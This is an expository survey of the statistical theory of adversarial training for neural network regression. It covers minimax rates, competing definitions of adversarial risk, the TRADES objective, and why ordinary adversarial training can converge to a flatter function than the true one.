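# Adversarial training as a nonparametric estimator: how robust-risk bounds for neural networks are derived

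## Nonparametric regression, its standard rate and neural networks as estimators

Adversarial training fits a predictive model, usually a neural network, to the worst small change of each training input instead of to the input itself. Engineers devised it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but on which a trained network goes badly wrong. Statisticians now treat it as an estimator, a procedure for estimating an unknown function from a sample, and study how fast its worst-case error falls as the sample grows. They compare this error with the error that the best estimators reach when nobody tampers with the inputs. That benchmark comes from nonparametric regression, a branch of statistics whose theory is much older than deep learning.

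### The model and two measures of error

A statistician observes n independent pairs of an input X and an outcome Y. The input is a point in the unit cube [0,1]^d, that is, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome is a single number that follows

Y = f*(X) + noise,

where the noise averages to zero at every input. The regression function f* is therefore the mean of Y given X, and the task is to produce an estimate f̂ of it from the n observations. A parametric method would assume a formula for f*, such as a straight line, and estimate its few coefficients. Nonparametric regression assumes only that f* is smooth to some degree.

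The Hölder index β measures how smooth a function is. For β between 0 and 1, a function is β-smooth if moving the input from x to x' changes the output by at most B‖x − x'‖^β, for some constant B. Functions with β = 1 are called Lipschitz, and their output changes by at most B times the change in input. For β above 1, let k be the largest integer strictly below β. The function must have bounded partial derivatives up to order k, and those of order k must satisfy the same inequality with exponent β − k. For example, a function with β = 2 has first partial derivatives that are bounded and Lipschitz. A Hölder class consists of all bounded functions that meet these conditions for a given β with one common constant.

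An estimate can have a small mean squared error and still have a large sup-norm error. The mean squared error is the average of (f̂(X) − f*(X))² over a fresh input X, while the sup-norm error is the largest value of |f̂(x) − f*(x)| over the cube. Suppose d = 1, inputs are uniform, and f̂ equals f* except on one narrow spike, a triangle of height 1 and base 0.001. A fresh input lands on the spike with probability 0.001, and the mean squared error is about 0.0003, but the sup-norm error is 1. Making the spike ten times narrower reduces the mean squared error tenfold and leaves the sup-norm error unchanged. An adversary who may shift the input can move a nearby input onto the spike, which is why the sup-norm appears often in the theory of attacks.

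Bounding the sup-norm error also requires a stronger assumption about the data. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) assumes that the density of the inputs stays above a positive constant on the whole cube. Otherwise, some region might contain very few observations, and no estimator could learn f* there. Such a region barely affects the mean squared error, because new inputs rarely fall in it either.

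Comparing estimators on a single f* is not meaningful, because a method that ignores the data and always returns that function has no error. Statisticians therefore judge each estimator by its worst-case risk over all f* in the class, and the best estimator is the one that makes this risk smallest. That smallest value is the minimax risk, and its rate describes how it shrinks with n, ignoring constants.

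### Where the standard rate comes from

Han (2015), in *Nonparametric Estimation*, a set of lecture slides, derives the rate from about the simplest estimator there is. To estimate f*(x), average the outcomes of all observations whose inputs fall in a small cube, or window, of side h around x. This average has a bias, because it mixes in values of f* at points up to a distance of order h away; for β up to 1, smoothness keeps the bias to order h^β. It also has a random error. The window holds about n·h^d observations, and averaging that many leaves noise of order 1/√(n·h^d). Squaring and adding gives

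mean squared error ≈ h^(2β) + 1/(n·h^d).

Wide windows make the bias large, and narrow ones contain too few observations. Up to constants the sum is smallest where its two terms are equal, at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), and there it has the order

n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

This is the standard rate. For β above 1, a plain average does not use all the smoothness. Han weights the observations so that the estimate would reproduce any polynomial of degree k exactly. This brings the bias back to h^β, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

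No other estimator improves on this order. To see why, suppose the cube is divided into h^(−d) cells and f* has a bump of height about h^β in each cell, pointing either up or down. About n·h^d observations fall in each cell, each with a signal of size h^β against noise of constant size, so the total evidence about a bump's direction is of order n·h^(2β+d). This is constant when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), so whatever the method, the directions of a sizeable fraction of the bumps cannot be determined reliably. Each wrong direction adds a squared error of order h^(2β) on its cell, which gives the standard rate again.

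Measuring error in the sup-norm adds a logarithmic factor to the rate, because the noise must now be small in all windows at once. The largest of M normal variables exceeds a typical one by a factor of order √(log M), so the random error grows to √(log n/(n·h^d)). The best window becomes slightly wider, and the squared sup-norm error is of order (log n/n)^(2β/(2β+d)). Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, showed that both this rate and the one without the logarithm are optimal, so no other method can avoid the logarithm in the sup-norm.

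The figures below are for a million observations of four inputs, with every constant set to 1. The window columns refer to the window that minimizes mean squared error.

| Smoothness β | Window side h | Observations per window | Mean squared error | Squared sup-norm error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0037 |

Real constants would change all of these numbers, but comparing the rows is still informative. A smoother function allows a wider window, which contains more observations to average. Cutting the mean squared error by another factor of ten also requires a smaller increase in data when the function is smoother. It takes a thousand times as much data at β = 1 and a hundred times as much at β = 2.

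The number of inputs, d, affects the rate more than any other quantity in the formula. With d = 100 and β = 1, the same million observations give about 0.76, which is too large for the estimate to be of much use. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, notes that even the very large samples common in deep learning are far too small to offset the effect of so many inputs.

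### Neural networks fitted by least squares

A feedforward network computes its output in layers, each of which multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of shifts. Every layer but the last then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), z ↦ max(z, 0), to each entry. The depth L is the number of layers, and the width W is the largest number of entries in any layer, so a network has at most L(W+1)² parameters. The function it computes is continuous and piecewise linear. Theorists usually also clip the output to a range known to contain the values of f*.

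The least-squares estimator f̂ is the network that minimises the average of (Y − f(X))² over the n observations, among all networks f of a chosen width and depth. Windows and local polynomials already attain the standard rate, but Schmidt-Hieber shows that networks can exploit additional structure in f*. If f* is a composition of functions that each depend on only a few variables, networks reach a rate that depends on the number of those variables rather than on d. For a sum of d one-variable functions, the rate is n^(−2β/(2β+1)) up to logarithms. With β = 1 and a million observations, this is 0.0001, ignoring the logarithms, for any number of inputs. Schmidt-Hieber also proves that wavelet estimators, a strong classical competitor, cannot exploit compositions in this way. For functions that are only β-smooth, networks have no such advantage, and the aim is to show that they do as well as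 the classical methods.

The proof uses two properties of the network class. The first is the approximation error, which is the distance from f* to the closest function that the class can represent. It depends only on the architecture, not on the data. The second is the size of the class. The class contains infinitely many functions, but most of them hardly differ from one another, so its size is measured by a covering number. For a given tolerance δ and distance between functions, the covering number N(δ) is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within δ of one of them. The distance must be chosen more carefully when an adversary can move the inputs.

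Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, bound covering numbers by rounding every weight to a fine grid, bounding how far this can move the output, and counting the rounded networks. For weights of size at most 1, log N(δ) is at most a constant times W²L·log((W+1)^L/δ), which is about W²L²·log W unless δ is extremely small. They also prove a lower bound of the same order.

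With these definitions the usual bound reads

mean squared error ≤ C · [ (approximation error)² + (log N(δ) + 1)/n ],

where C depends on the noise level and on the range of the functions. Ou and Bölcskei take δ to be the square of the approximation error. The argument behind the bound is worth knowing, because the proofs for adversarial training modify it step by step.

Write f° for the network closest to f*. Since f̂ minimises the squared error on the sample, it does at least as well there as f°. Substituting Y = f* + noise and expanding the squares gives

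average of (f̂ − f*)² ≤ average of (f° − f*)² + 2 · average of noise·(f̂ − f°),

with all averages over the observed inputs. The average of (f° − f*)² is at most the squared approximation error, if one measures that error in the sup-norm. The noise average would vanish in expectation for any function fixed in advance, but f̂ depends on the same noise and tends to follow it. This is where the cover comes in. Replace f̂ by the nearest of the N(δ) covering functions. For each of these the noise average is a random variable of size about (its distance to f°)/√n, and the largest of N(δ) such variables is bigger by a factor of order √(log N(δ)). So the noise average is at most of order √(log N(δ)/n) times the distance between f̂ and f°. By the elementary inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b², suitably weighted, one can absorb that distance into the other terms, and log N(δ)/n is what remains. To pass from the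 observed inputs to a fresh one costs another term of the same order.

What is left is a balance much like the one for windows. Networks can bring the approximation error for β-smooth functions down to about (W²L²)^(−β/d). Writing S for W²L² and ignoring logarithms, the bound becomes

S^(−2β/d) + S/n,

which is the window formula with S in the place of the number of windows, h^(−d). The best choice is S = n^(d/(2β+d)), and the standard rate follows. For a million observations, d = 4 and β = 1, this gives S = 10,000, exactly the number of windows of side 0.1 in the cube, and hence a product of width and depth of about 100.

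### The logarithms, and their removal in 2026

Logarithmic factors can be too large to ignore. Schmidt-Hieber's bound for sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, exceeds the standard rate by a factor of log³ n. At a million observations that factor is about 2,600, which is large enough to outweigh the 0.01 in the table. Schmidt-Hieber suspected that most of it was an artefact of the proof.

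Later work confirmed this case by case. Ou and Bölcskei obtained the exact rate n^(−2/3) for Lipschitz functions of one variable, where the best earlier bound had an extra factor of log⁶ n. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, covered any number of inputs for β up to 1, but with an activation function they designed instead of the ReLU. They also point to a spline-based ReLU estimator from 2022 that attains the rate in probability. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, proved in October that least squares with ordinary ReLU networks reaches n^(−2β/(2β+d)) with no logarithm for every β and d. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, bounded weights and clipped output, and holds for any distribution of inputs on the cube.

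The improvement is in the approximation error. To approximate a smooth function, a network divides the cube into K^d cells, and its weights store the coefficients of a local Taylor polynomial for each cell. Storing every coefficient separately takes about log K digits per coefficient, which is where the logarithm comes from. But the coefficients of a smooth function vary smoothly from cell to cell, so a few of them nearly determine the next. Nagler's construction stores only their higher-order differences, using a bounded number of digits for each, and recovers the coefficients by recursion. This reduces the approximation error to the order (W²L²·log W)^(−β/d).

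The approximation error cannot fall further for ReLU networks of this size with bounded weights. The logarithm of the covering number of a Hölder class is of order δ^(−d/β), and any class that comes within δ of all its members must have a log covering number of at least that order. For the networks, this logarithm is of order W²L²·log W, and equating the two orders gives exactly Nagler's error. Substituting into Ou and Bölcskei's inequality then gives the regression result.

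These theorems concern a network that minimises the squared error over the whole class, exactly or very nearly, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Schmidt-Hieber tracks the gap between the squared error that training reaches and the true minimum, and shows that once this gap is large, it determines both the lower and upper bounds on the risk, even with a good architecture.

These theorems also bound only the mean squared error, so a network may satisfy them and still have spikes. Imaizumi explains that the sup-norm error, the largest error at any point, is harder to analyze for deep networks than for older kernel and series estimators, because those are weighted sums of basis functions and deep networks have no such form. One remedy is to limit how steep the network can be, as *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) does.

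### Adversarial examples and the training objective

Adversarial examples exploit instability of this kind. Imaizumi recalls the best-known case, in which a network took a picture of a panda for a gibbon after researchers had added very fine noise to it. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, mention attacks that change a single pixel of an image or put a sticker on a traffic sign. Adversarial training builds the attack into the fit. Let the attack radius r be the largest distance by which the adversary may move an input. In place of the least-squares criterion, the method minimises over networks f the quantity

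(1/n) · Σᵢ max { (Yᵢ − f(x'))² : x' within distance r of Xᵢ }.

In practice this takes two nested loops. The inner loop holds the network fixed and searches, for each observation, for the point x' near Xᵢ at which the loss is largest, usually by gradient ascent on the input. After each search, the outer loop takes a gradient descent step on the weights, using those points in place of the original inputs. Imaizumi studies the exact minimiser and does not analyse how well the loops perform.

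## Three definitions of adversarial risk in regression

Adversarial training minimises an average over the observed inputs. To judge the network it produces, one needs a matching quantity for fresh inputs, and statisticians have used at least three. Each is a mean over a fresh input X of the largest squared gap that an adversary can cause by moving X to some point x' within distance r. They differ in what the estimate is compared with:

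(a) outcome risk = mean of max (f̂(x') − Y)²

(b) fixed-truth risk = mean of max (f̂(x') − f*(X))²

(c) moving-truth risk = mean of max (f̂(x') − f*(x'))²

These names are only descriptive. Most papers write "adversarial risk" for whichever version they use, so rates for different risks can easily look comparable when they are not. The adversarial norm of a function is the square root of the mean, over X, of its largest squared value within distance r of X. Averaging over the n observed inputs instead gives the empirical adversarial norm. The square root of the moving-truth risk is the adversarial norm of f̂ − f*.

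At r = 0 the adversary cannot change the input, so the fixed-truth and moving-truth risks both equal the mean squared error, and the outcome risk equals the mean squared error plus the noise variance. For positive r, a small mean squared error does not guarantee a small adversarial risk. The narrow spike in the earlier example barely affects the mean squared error, but an adversary with r = 0.05 can reach its peak from a tenth of all inputs, so the moving-truth risk is about 0.1. Peng and Yang give a more extreme case, in which r is e^(−n) and the estimate is wrong at about e^n equally spaced points. These points have probability zero, so the mean squared error can still be optimal. But the adversary can reach one of them from every input, so the fixed-truth risk does not converge.

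All three definitions concern attacks on future inputs. The training sample is clean, and the adversary acts only after f̂ has been fitted. In data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker alters training observations so that the statistician fits a worse function. Adversarial training also changes the training inputs, but the statistician makes those changes to imitate later attacks. Peng and Yang warn that results about poisoning, including minimax rates for Lipschitz functions when an attacker rewrites part of the sample, may not carry over to attacks on future inputs, and that the proofs may not either. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, also list work on corrupted training data as a separate setting.

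### What the adversary knows, and whether the truth moves

The outcome risk is the oldest of the three in machine learning. Peng and Yang trace it to the early papers on adversarial examples, and its sample average is the usual objective of adversarial training. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, analyse it for general loss functions as well as the squared one. The adversary sees the input and its noisy outcome before choosing x', and the outcome does not change. This is a natural assumption for images, since a picture of a panda still shows a panda after a small perturbation, and its label contains little randomness for the adversary to exploit. In regression the noise may be large, and knowing it in advance gives the adversary a significant advantage.

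The fixed-truth risk removes that advantage. Peng and Yang show that it equals

mean of max E[(f̂(x') − Y)² | X] − variance of the noise,

where E[ · | X] is the average over outcomes at the original input X. In other words, the adversary has to choose x' before the outcome appears, and can maximise only the expected loss. Doing this perfectly still requires knowing both f̂ and f*. An attacker who has data but does not know f* could substitute an estimate of it. Where even that is unrealistic, Peng and Yang suggest reading the quantity as a measure of the worst possible degradation, not as a forecast of what an actual attacker would do.

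This version has become the usual one in work on minimax rates. Peng and Yang use it, as do Hou and colleagues for very wide networks whose training behaves like kernel regression. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) uses it for estimators that fit the training data closely, and it also appears in several studies of linear regression. In the earlier *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024), Peng and Yang used a sup-norm version, which measures error at the worst input, whereas the fixed-truth risk averages over inputs.

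In the moving-truth risk, the correct value changes with the input. If x' is the actual new input, such as a patient's true dose rather than a misreported one, a good estimate should return f*(x'). The adversary picks the point near X where f̂ is furthest from f*, which requires knowing f* throughout the neighbourhood. Imaizumi uses this risk to bound the sup-norm error. The corresponding training objective replaces the outcome Yᵢ with a pilot estimate of f*, such as a nearest-neighbour average, evaluated at the moved point x', so that the target moves with the input, at least approximately.

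The choice of definition matters even when the estimate is perfect. For example, let f̂(x) = f*(x) = x on [0,1], with uniform inputs and noise that is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The adversary can always move the input by r in some direction, so the fixed-truth risk is r² for any r up to 1/2. The moving-truth risk is zero. For the outcome risk, the adversary sees the sign of the noise and moves the input the opposite way, which gives a loss of (0.5 + r)² away from the boundary. The table has the values for r = 0.05.

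| Risk | Estimate compared with | Adversary knows, besides f̂ | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (a) | Y | X and Y | 0.25 | about 0.30 |
| Fixed-truth (b) | f*(X) | X and f*(X) | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Moving-truth (c) | f*(x') | X and f* near X | 0 | 0 |

Here, an attack that uses the outcome raises the outcome risk by about 0.05, roughly twenty times the 0.0025 increase that an adversary can achieve without seeing the outcome.

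Research on classification makes the same distinction under other names. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) distinguishes "corrupted-instance" or "constant-in-the-ball" risks, in which the label stays fixed, from "exact-in-the-ball" and "error-region" risks. With a fixed label, even the best possible classifier has positive risk if the two classes lie less than 2r apart, because the adversary can then move members of both to the same point.

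### Inequalities between the three

The fixed-truth and moving-truth risks differ only through the variation of f* itself. To see this, write

f̂(x') − f*(X) = [f̂(x') − f*(x')] + [f*(x') − f*(X)].

Since (u + v)² ≤ 2u² + 2v², squaring, taking the largest value over x' and averaging over X gives

fixed-truth risk ≤ 2 · moving-truth risk + 2 · ω(r)²,

where ω(r) is the largest change in f* between two points within distance r. For β-smooth functions ω(r) is at most of order r^β when β ≤ 1, and of order r when β > 1, because additional smoothness does not prevent a function from having a slope. Peng and Yang build their upper bound on this inequality. The second term does not depend on the estimator, so whoever designs one can work only on the first. The same term reappears in the minimax rate under the fixed-truth risk.

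The factors of 2 are there for convenience. By the triangle inequality, the square roots of the two risks differ by at most ω(r), which is a sharper bound, and the straight line attains it. So if f* hardly changes within distance r, the choice between the two risks makes little difference.

When f* does change, the moving-truth and fixed-truth risks can rank estimates differently. Suppose f* is a sine wave of amplitude A that completes one full cycle over a distance r, with a whole number of cycles in [0,1]. The perfect estimate f̂ = f* has moving-truth risk zero, while the constant estimate f̂ = 0 has A². Under the fixed-truth risk, the constant estimate has only A²/2, because moving the input does not change its output. The perfect estimate has about 2.8A², because from any X the adversary can reach both the top and the bottom of the wave. A smooth function cannot have tall waves this narrow,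 and ω(r) accounts for that. Still, someone who wants to learn f* and someone who wants stable predictions may reasonably prefer different estimates in this example.

Comparing the outcome risk with the fixed-truth risk requires an identity that Peng and Yang also use. Near a given X, let m be the midpoint between the largest and smallest values that f̂ takes within distance r, and let w be half the difference between them. For any fixed number t, the largest value of |f̂(x') − t| is then |m − t| + w. The first part measures how far the estimate is off centre, and the second how much it varies. Setting t = Y gives the outcome risk, and t = f*(X) the fixed-truth risk. With σ² for the variance of the noise, it follows that

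σ² + fixed-truth risk ≤ outcome risk ≤ (σ + √(fixed-truth risk))².

The left inequality holds because an adversary who sees the outcome can do at least as well as one who doesn't, and the right inequality follows again from the triangle inequality. Peng and Yang also prove upper bounds of this kind for other powers of the error. The two bounds imply that if an estimator's fixed-truth risk tends to zero, its outcome risk tends to σ², the smallest possible value. The outcome risk may converge much more slowly than the fixed-truth risk, because the upper bound contains the term 2σ√(fixed-truth risk). With a fixed-truth risk of 0.0025 and σ = 0.5, this term is 0.05, which is nearly all of the increase in the table.

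The two risks also have different minimisers. In general f* does not minimise the outcome risk, and Imaizumi shows that ordinary adversarial training can therefore converge to a function other than f*.

### The TRADES objective

The fixed-truth risk contains the unknown f*, so nobody can minimise its sample average directly. A popular training method called TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns out to be a workable substitute. Its objective adds a penalty for instability to the ordinary loss. With the squared loss and equal weights it is

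T = mean of (f̂(X) − Y)² + mean of max (f̂(x') − f̂(X))².

The penalty compares the estimate with itself, so neither f* nor the outcome enters it. Peng and Yang prove that

(T − σ²)/5 ≤ fixed-truth risk ≤ 2(T − σ²).

Subtracting σ² from T turns its first term into the mean squared error. The upper bound follows from writing f̂(x') − f*(X) as the change in the estimate, f̂(x') − f̂(X), plus the error at the original input, f̂(X) − f*(X), and applying (u + v)² ≤ 2u² + 2v². For the lower bound, the fixed-truth risk is at least the mean squared error because the adversary may leave the input unchanged. By the identity above, the risk is also at least the mean of w². The estimate can move from f̂(X) by at most the full width 2w, so the penalty is at most four times the mean of w², and the risk is at least a quarter of the penalty. Adding one fifth of the first bound to four fifths of the second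 gives the lower bound (T − σ²)/5.

Chaining the inequalities shows that a function minimising T over a class has at most ten times the smallest fixed-truth risk in that class. Minimising T therefore gives the same rate of convergence as minimising the fixed-truth risk itself, since rates ignore constant factors. A factor of ten could matter a great deal in practice, but it is only a worst-case bound. For example, on the straight line with f̂ = f*, both T − σ² and the fixed-truth risk equal r².

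The comparison is between population means, so it does not by itself show that a network minimising the sample version of T comes close to the minimum.

### Adversarial excess risk

Part of the damage from an attack is unavoidable. For the straight line, the adversary can move the inputs X and X + 2r to their midpoint X + r, where the estimate has only one value but the true answers differ by 2r. If that value is at distance u from one answer, it is at least 2r − u from the other, so the two squared errors average at least r². At r = 0.05 the unit interval divides exactly into such pairs, so no function has a fixed-truth risk below r² = 0.0025. The estimate f̂ = f* reaches this minimum, which more data cannot lower.

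One may therefore want to measure only the part of the risk that is due to estimation. For this purpose Liu and colleagues use the adversarial excess risk:

outcome risk of f̂ − smallest outcome risk in a reference class.

The paper's reference class contains all functions in a Hölder class and all networks in the class used for training. Including the networks ensures that the excess risk is never negative. In the paper's notation, f* is the function in the Hölder class with the smallest adversarial risk, and f₀ is the regression function.

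The benchmark rises with r. In the example, the smallest outcome risk without an attack is σ² = 0.25. With r = 0.05, it is at least 0.2525, by the argument about pairs and the inequality between the two risks, and evaluating f* gives an upper bound of about 0.30. Adversarial excess risk subtracts this benchmark, so it excludes the unavoidable harm. If it tends to zero, the estimator does about as well under attack as any function in the class could, which may still be badly. The estimator f̂ may also remain far from f*, since f* need not be the function that sets the benchmark.

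The fixed-truth risk is also an excess risk, but with a different benchmark. It equals the risk under an adversary who cannot see the outcome, minus σ², the best possible risk without an attack. It therefore includes all the harm the adversary does, even harm that no estimator could avoid. If r stays fixed while n grows, the fixed-truth risk of every estimator of the straight line stays at r² or above, while an adversarial excess risk could in principle vanish. A faster rate for the adversarial excess risk is therefore not evidence of a more robust estimator.

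### Attacks as shifts of the distribution

The adversary can also be described as replacing the whole data distribution with a nearby one, so that the estimator faces ordinary data from the new distribution. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) distinguishes this distribution-perturbing adversary from the data-perturbing adversary, which moves each input separately. Liu and colleagues prove that in regression the two can do equal harm.

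The theorem uses a distance between distributions. Think of each distribution as a heap of sand, and of all the ways to carry the sand so that one heap becomes the other. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is at most r exactly when some plan turns one heap into the other without carrying any grain further than r. Liu and colleagues consider all distributions Q of input and outcome that satisfy two conditions:

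- The outcome has the same distribution under Q as in the original data.
- For each value y of the outcome, the inputs that go with y have a distribution within r of the original one, in infinity-Wasserstein distance.

If the loss and the function f are continuous, and inputs and outcomes are bounded, the adversarial risk of f equals the largest ordinary risk of f over all such Q.

The proof first shows that some permitted Q has an ordinary risk equal to the adversarial risk. Because the loss is continuous, it reaches its maximum at some point within r of each input, and Aumann's measurable selection theorem guarantees that these points can be chosen so that they define a random variable. Moving every input to its chosen point produces a new distribution whose ordinary risk equals the adversarial risk. This distribution is a permitted Q because no input has moved further than r and no outcome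 has changed. The second half of the proof shows that no permitted Q has a higher risk. For any permitted Q, some transport plan matches each input under Q with an original input that is within r of it and has the same outcome. The loss at the shifted input is at most the largest loss within r of the original, so averaging shows that the ordinary risk under Q is at most the adversarial risk.

Outcomes must stay fixed, because the outcome risk does not let the adversary change Y. Liu and colleagues fix them by treating each value of y separately. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) sets the distance between observations with different outcomes to infinity, and notes the same correspondence between bounded moves and the infinity-Wasserstein distance. The more common 1-Wasserstein distance limits only the average move, so the largest risk over the distributions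 it allows can be far higher than under the infinity-Wasserstein distance. At r = 0.01, for example, it would let an adversary move one input in a hundred across the entire unit interval.

ReLU networks and the squared loss are both continuous, so they meet the continuity condition. The condition excludes window averages and other estimators that jump from cell to cell. Some such condition is necessary, because the mean of the largest loss may not exist for an arbitrary function. Pydi and Jog show that enlarging a Borel set by r in every direction can produce a set that is not Borel, which leaves the probability of a successful attack undefined. They fix this for classifiers on Euclidean space by using the larger family of Lebesgue-measurable sets. The boundedness condition is more restrictive for regression, because it rules out Gaussian noise.

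The fixed-truth risk fits the same theorem because it is the outcome risk for data without noise, with f*(X) in place of Y. The moving-truth risk corresponds to a different kind of shift, called covariate shift, which Peng and Yang describe as a perturbation of the marginal distribution. The distribution of the inputs changes, but the outcome depends on the input as before, as when a model fitted in one hospital is used in another with older patients. The two-part argument above still applies if the new input distribution lies within r of the old one in infinity-Wasserstein distance, f̂ − f* is continuous, and the noise has the same variance everywhere. The worst mean squared prediction error is then σ² plus the moving-truth risk. A bound on the adversarial norm of f̂ − f* is therefore also a guarantee for new populations whose inputs differ only slightly from those in the sample.

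## Why ordinary adversarial training can converge to the wrong function

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the sample average of the outcome risk, in which the adversary perturbs the input but the outcome Y does not change. If r stays fixed as n grows and the network class is rich enough, the fitted network should approach the function with the smallest outcome risk. That function is usually flatter than f*, and more data does not remove the difference.

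### The slope penalty

Take a single input and a differentiable function f. Moving the input by t changes the output by about t·f'(X), so the residual becomes Y − f(X) − t·f'(X). The adversary picks t = r or t = −r, whichever makes the residual larger in absolute value. The largest loss is therefore about

(|Y − f(X)| + r|f'(X)|)²,

and its mean is

mean of (Y − f(X))² + 2r · mean of |Y − f(X)|·|f'(X)| + r² · mean of f'(X)².

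The first term is the ordinary squared loss, which f* minimises, and the other two penalise steepness. When f = f*, the residual is the noise, so if the noise is independent of X, the middle term equals 2r times the mean absolute value of the noise times the mean steepness of f*.

We can show that f* is not the minimiser by shrinking it a small fraction t of the way towards a constant. If the noise is symmetric, the middle term falls roughly in proportion to t, while the squared loss rises only in proportion to t². So for small enough t, the shrunken function has a lower outcome risk than f*, unless f* is constant or there is no noise.

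The penalty grows with the noise because an adversary gains more by enlarging a residual that is already large. Adding 1 to a residual of 1 raises the squared loss by 3, but adding 1 to a residual of 10 raises it by 21. The penalty does not depend on the sample size, so for fixed r, more data does not weaken it.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) proves a general version for small r. For any smooth enough loss and any number of inputs, the mean worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus r times the mean size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than r. If the adversary can move every coordinate by up to r, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

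### The linear case in full

For linear functions the formula is exact, as Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) note in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*. Let X and the noise be independent standard normal variables, let f*(x) = x, and fit f(x) = ax with a ≥ 0. The residual is

Y − aX = (1 − a)X + noise,

which is normal with variance s² = (1 − a)² + 1. The mean absolute value of such a variable is s√(2/π), or about 0.80s. Squaring |Y − aX| + ra and averaging gives

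outcome risk = s² + 2ras√(2/π) + r²a².

At the true slope a = 1, the derivative of the adversarial risk with respect to a is 2r√(2/π) + 2r², which is positive for every r > 0, so a slightly smaller slope always has lower risk. The minimising slope is about 0.92 at r = 0.1 and 0.52 at r = 0.5. For small r it is roughly 1 − 0.80rσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so the bias grows roughly in proportion to σ.

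The table compares the true slope with the minimising one under all the measures of error defined so far.

| r | Slope | Mean squared error | Outcome risk | Fixed-truth risk | Moving-truth risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.170 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.007 | 1.162 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.048 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.233 | 1.758 | 0.499 | 0.477 |

The flatter line is better only by the outcome risk. Its fixed-truth risk is two to three times that of f*, so someone who wants predictions close to f*(X) under attack does worse by minimising the outcome risk, even though the training is meant to give robustness. The bias also matters at modest sample sizes. Ordinary least squares has a mean squared error of about 1/n here, which falls below 0.007 at about 150 observations.

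Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, work out the case without noise, in which the outcome risk and the fixed-truth risk coincide. The best slope is exactly 1 up to r = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, then falls, and is zero from r ≈ 1.25 on. It stays at 1 at first because a perfect fit leaves no residual for the adversary to enlarge. Lowering the slope by a small amount u creates a residual, which adds about 2ru√(2/π) to the risk, while the smaller slope itself reduces the risk by about 2r²u. The reduction is larger only when r exceeds √(2/π). With noise, the best slope starts to fall as soon as r is above zero, and it reaches zero at a smaller r. Ribeiro and colleagues give the exact radius at which all fitted coefficients become zero, which for large samples in this example is about 0.89.

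### What a flexible function does instead

A straight line through the origin can respond to the penalty only by lowering its slope everywhere, but a network has more options. In the earlier example, f*(x) = x on [0,1], with uniform inputs and noise of +0.5 or −0.5. As long as f stays within 0.5 of f*, the average of |Y − f(X)| over the two noise values is exactly 0.5. The middle term of the expansion is then r times the mean of |f'|, which for an increasing function is r times the total rise, f(1) − f(0).

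Flattening f at the two ends of the interval, where f* is lowest and highest, reduces the total rise with the least added mean squared error. Rearranging the slope in the middle does not change the total rise. Holding f constant over a length c at each end reduces the penalty by 2cr and adds 2c³/3 to the mean squared error, so the best choice is about c = √r. At r = 0.05, the resulting function follows the line between 0.22 and 0.78 and is constant outside that range. Its exact outcome risk, computed without the expansion, is 0.286, compared with 0.301 for f*.

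The mean squared error of the flattened line is only 0.0075, so a test on unperturbed data might not reveal the problem. The sup-norm error is 0.22, which occurs at the two endpoints. Interior peaks and troughs lose height too, because cutting them also reduces the total movement of the function. The problem matters less in image classification, where labels contain little noise.

### Imaizumi's inconsistency result

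An estimator is inconsistent if it fails to approach f* as the sample grows. Imaizumi proves that ordinary adversarial training can be inconsistent, in the following sense. For n ≥ 3 there exist

- a noise distribution with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's,
- a Lipschitz regression function f*,
- a distribution of the inputs, and
- a radius r between 0 and 1,

such that, with probability at least one half, the mean squared error of the fitted network is at least a positive constant. The sup-norm error is at least as large as the root of the mean squared error, so it does not vanish either.

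The proof constructs one example. With a single input it looks like this: X is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, f* is −1 at the first point and +1 at the second, the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and r = 0.5. From 0.3 the adversary can reach every point up to 0.8, and from 0.7 every point down to 0.2. So for any x' between 0.2 and 0.8, the adversary can move all the training inputs to x', and the training criterion is at least the average of (Yᵢ − f(x'))². That average is smallest when f(x') is the mean outcome Ȳ, and the constant function Ȳ attains this minimum. Every minimiser must therefore equal Ȳ on the whole interval, which contains both 0.3 and 0.7. Its mean squared error is

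½(Ȳ + 1)² + ½(Ȳ − 1)² = 1 + Ȳ²,

which is at least 1 in every sample, so the example is stronger than the proposition requires.

The proposition shows only that such a case exists, so it does not imply that adversarial training fails for a typical f* or radius. The example is extreme because the attack can move either input past the other, to a point where the true value is the opposite, and the noise has almost no effect. The input distribution also has no density, although Imaizumi assumes one for the positive results in the same paper.

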